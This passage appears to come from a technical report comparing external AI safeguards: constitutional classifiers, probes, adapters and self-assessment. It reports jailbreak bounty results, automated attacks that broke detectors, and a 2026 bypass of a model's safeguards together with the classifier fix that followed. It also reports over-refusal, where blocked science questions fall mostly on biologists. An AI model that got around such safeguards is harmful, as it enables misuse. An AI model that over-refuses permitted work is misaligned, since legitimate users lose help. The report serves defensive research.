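| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier used 50% more computation and halved the rate of high-risk jailbreaks. Later systems kept that gain with a fraction of the computation, so improving the design helped more than adding computation. The final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

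The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weak. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and prizes partway through. No tester in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. But experts outside the program did find such jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

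These results are not comparable with the attack success rates for adapters. One high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is a rate per attempt, and a success required detailed answers to several questions. Nasr and colleagues counted a case as broken if any of many attempts worked. They broke four other detectors in most cases, so putting the safeguard outside the model is not enough to make it robust. In a fair comparison, the same testers would attack the same model with a LoRA safeguard and with a classifier.

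Developers can also reuse more of the main model than a probe does. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's last layer to detect harmful prompts. This added an estimated compute overhead of about 4% and slightly outperformed a separate guard that used a quarter as much compute as the main model. They did not test it against adaptive attacks.

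In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the server has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier had flagged. It helps a provider find misuse but runs too late to block the reply.

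External safeguards can also cause a great deal of over-refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. Average figures may hide this problem, because the refusal rate across all traffic can be low even when some users, such as biologists, receive most of the refusals.

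An external safeguard also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports on an 11-month gap in this protection. The same mistake could happen with a separate adapter or a soft prompt, but not with a merged adapter.

### Responding to a new attack

In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic restored access on July 1. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests, but Anthropic sends flagged requests to an older model instead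 of refusing them, so false alarms disrupt users less. The engineering took less time than the June and July dates suggest because part of the delay came from reviewing the case with the government.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work to update Fable 5's biology classifier and reduce over-refusal, which is longer than training a small safeguard usually takes. Staff rewrote the rules, consulted experts, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the update cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. A new adapter or soft prompt would need similar data and checks. Circuit breakers took only 20 minutes to train, so an even smaller safeguard would hardly shorten the whole process.

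An external guard saves the most work during testing. It can only pass or block a conversation, so developers can measure many of its mistakes on saved conversations. A new adapter, soft prompt or steering vector can change any answer, so developers have to generate new answers to check refusals and ordinary abilities, just as they would after full fine-tuning. Like a guard, a probe doesn't change the answers, but it may need retraining whenever the main model changes.

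Separate adapters are easier to deploy and withdraw than new model weights. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* lists fast swapping between adapters as one of the benefits of PEFT. A server can keep the old and new versions in memory together, try the new one on a small share of requests and switch back if refusals rise. With full fine-tuning or merged adapters, this requires running two complete models. Soft prompts and steering vectors take up even less memory than adapters. Rolling back any of these safeguards also restores the vulnerability that the update was meant to fix.

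Providers that host many customized models can update a shared guard model once for all customers, but they need to test a new safety adapter with each customer's own adapter because it may interact differently with each one.
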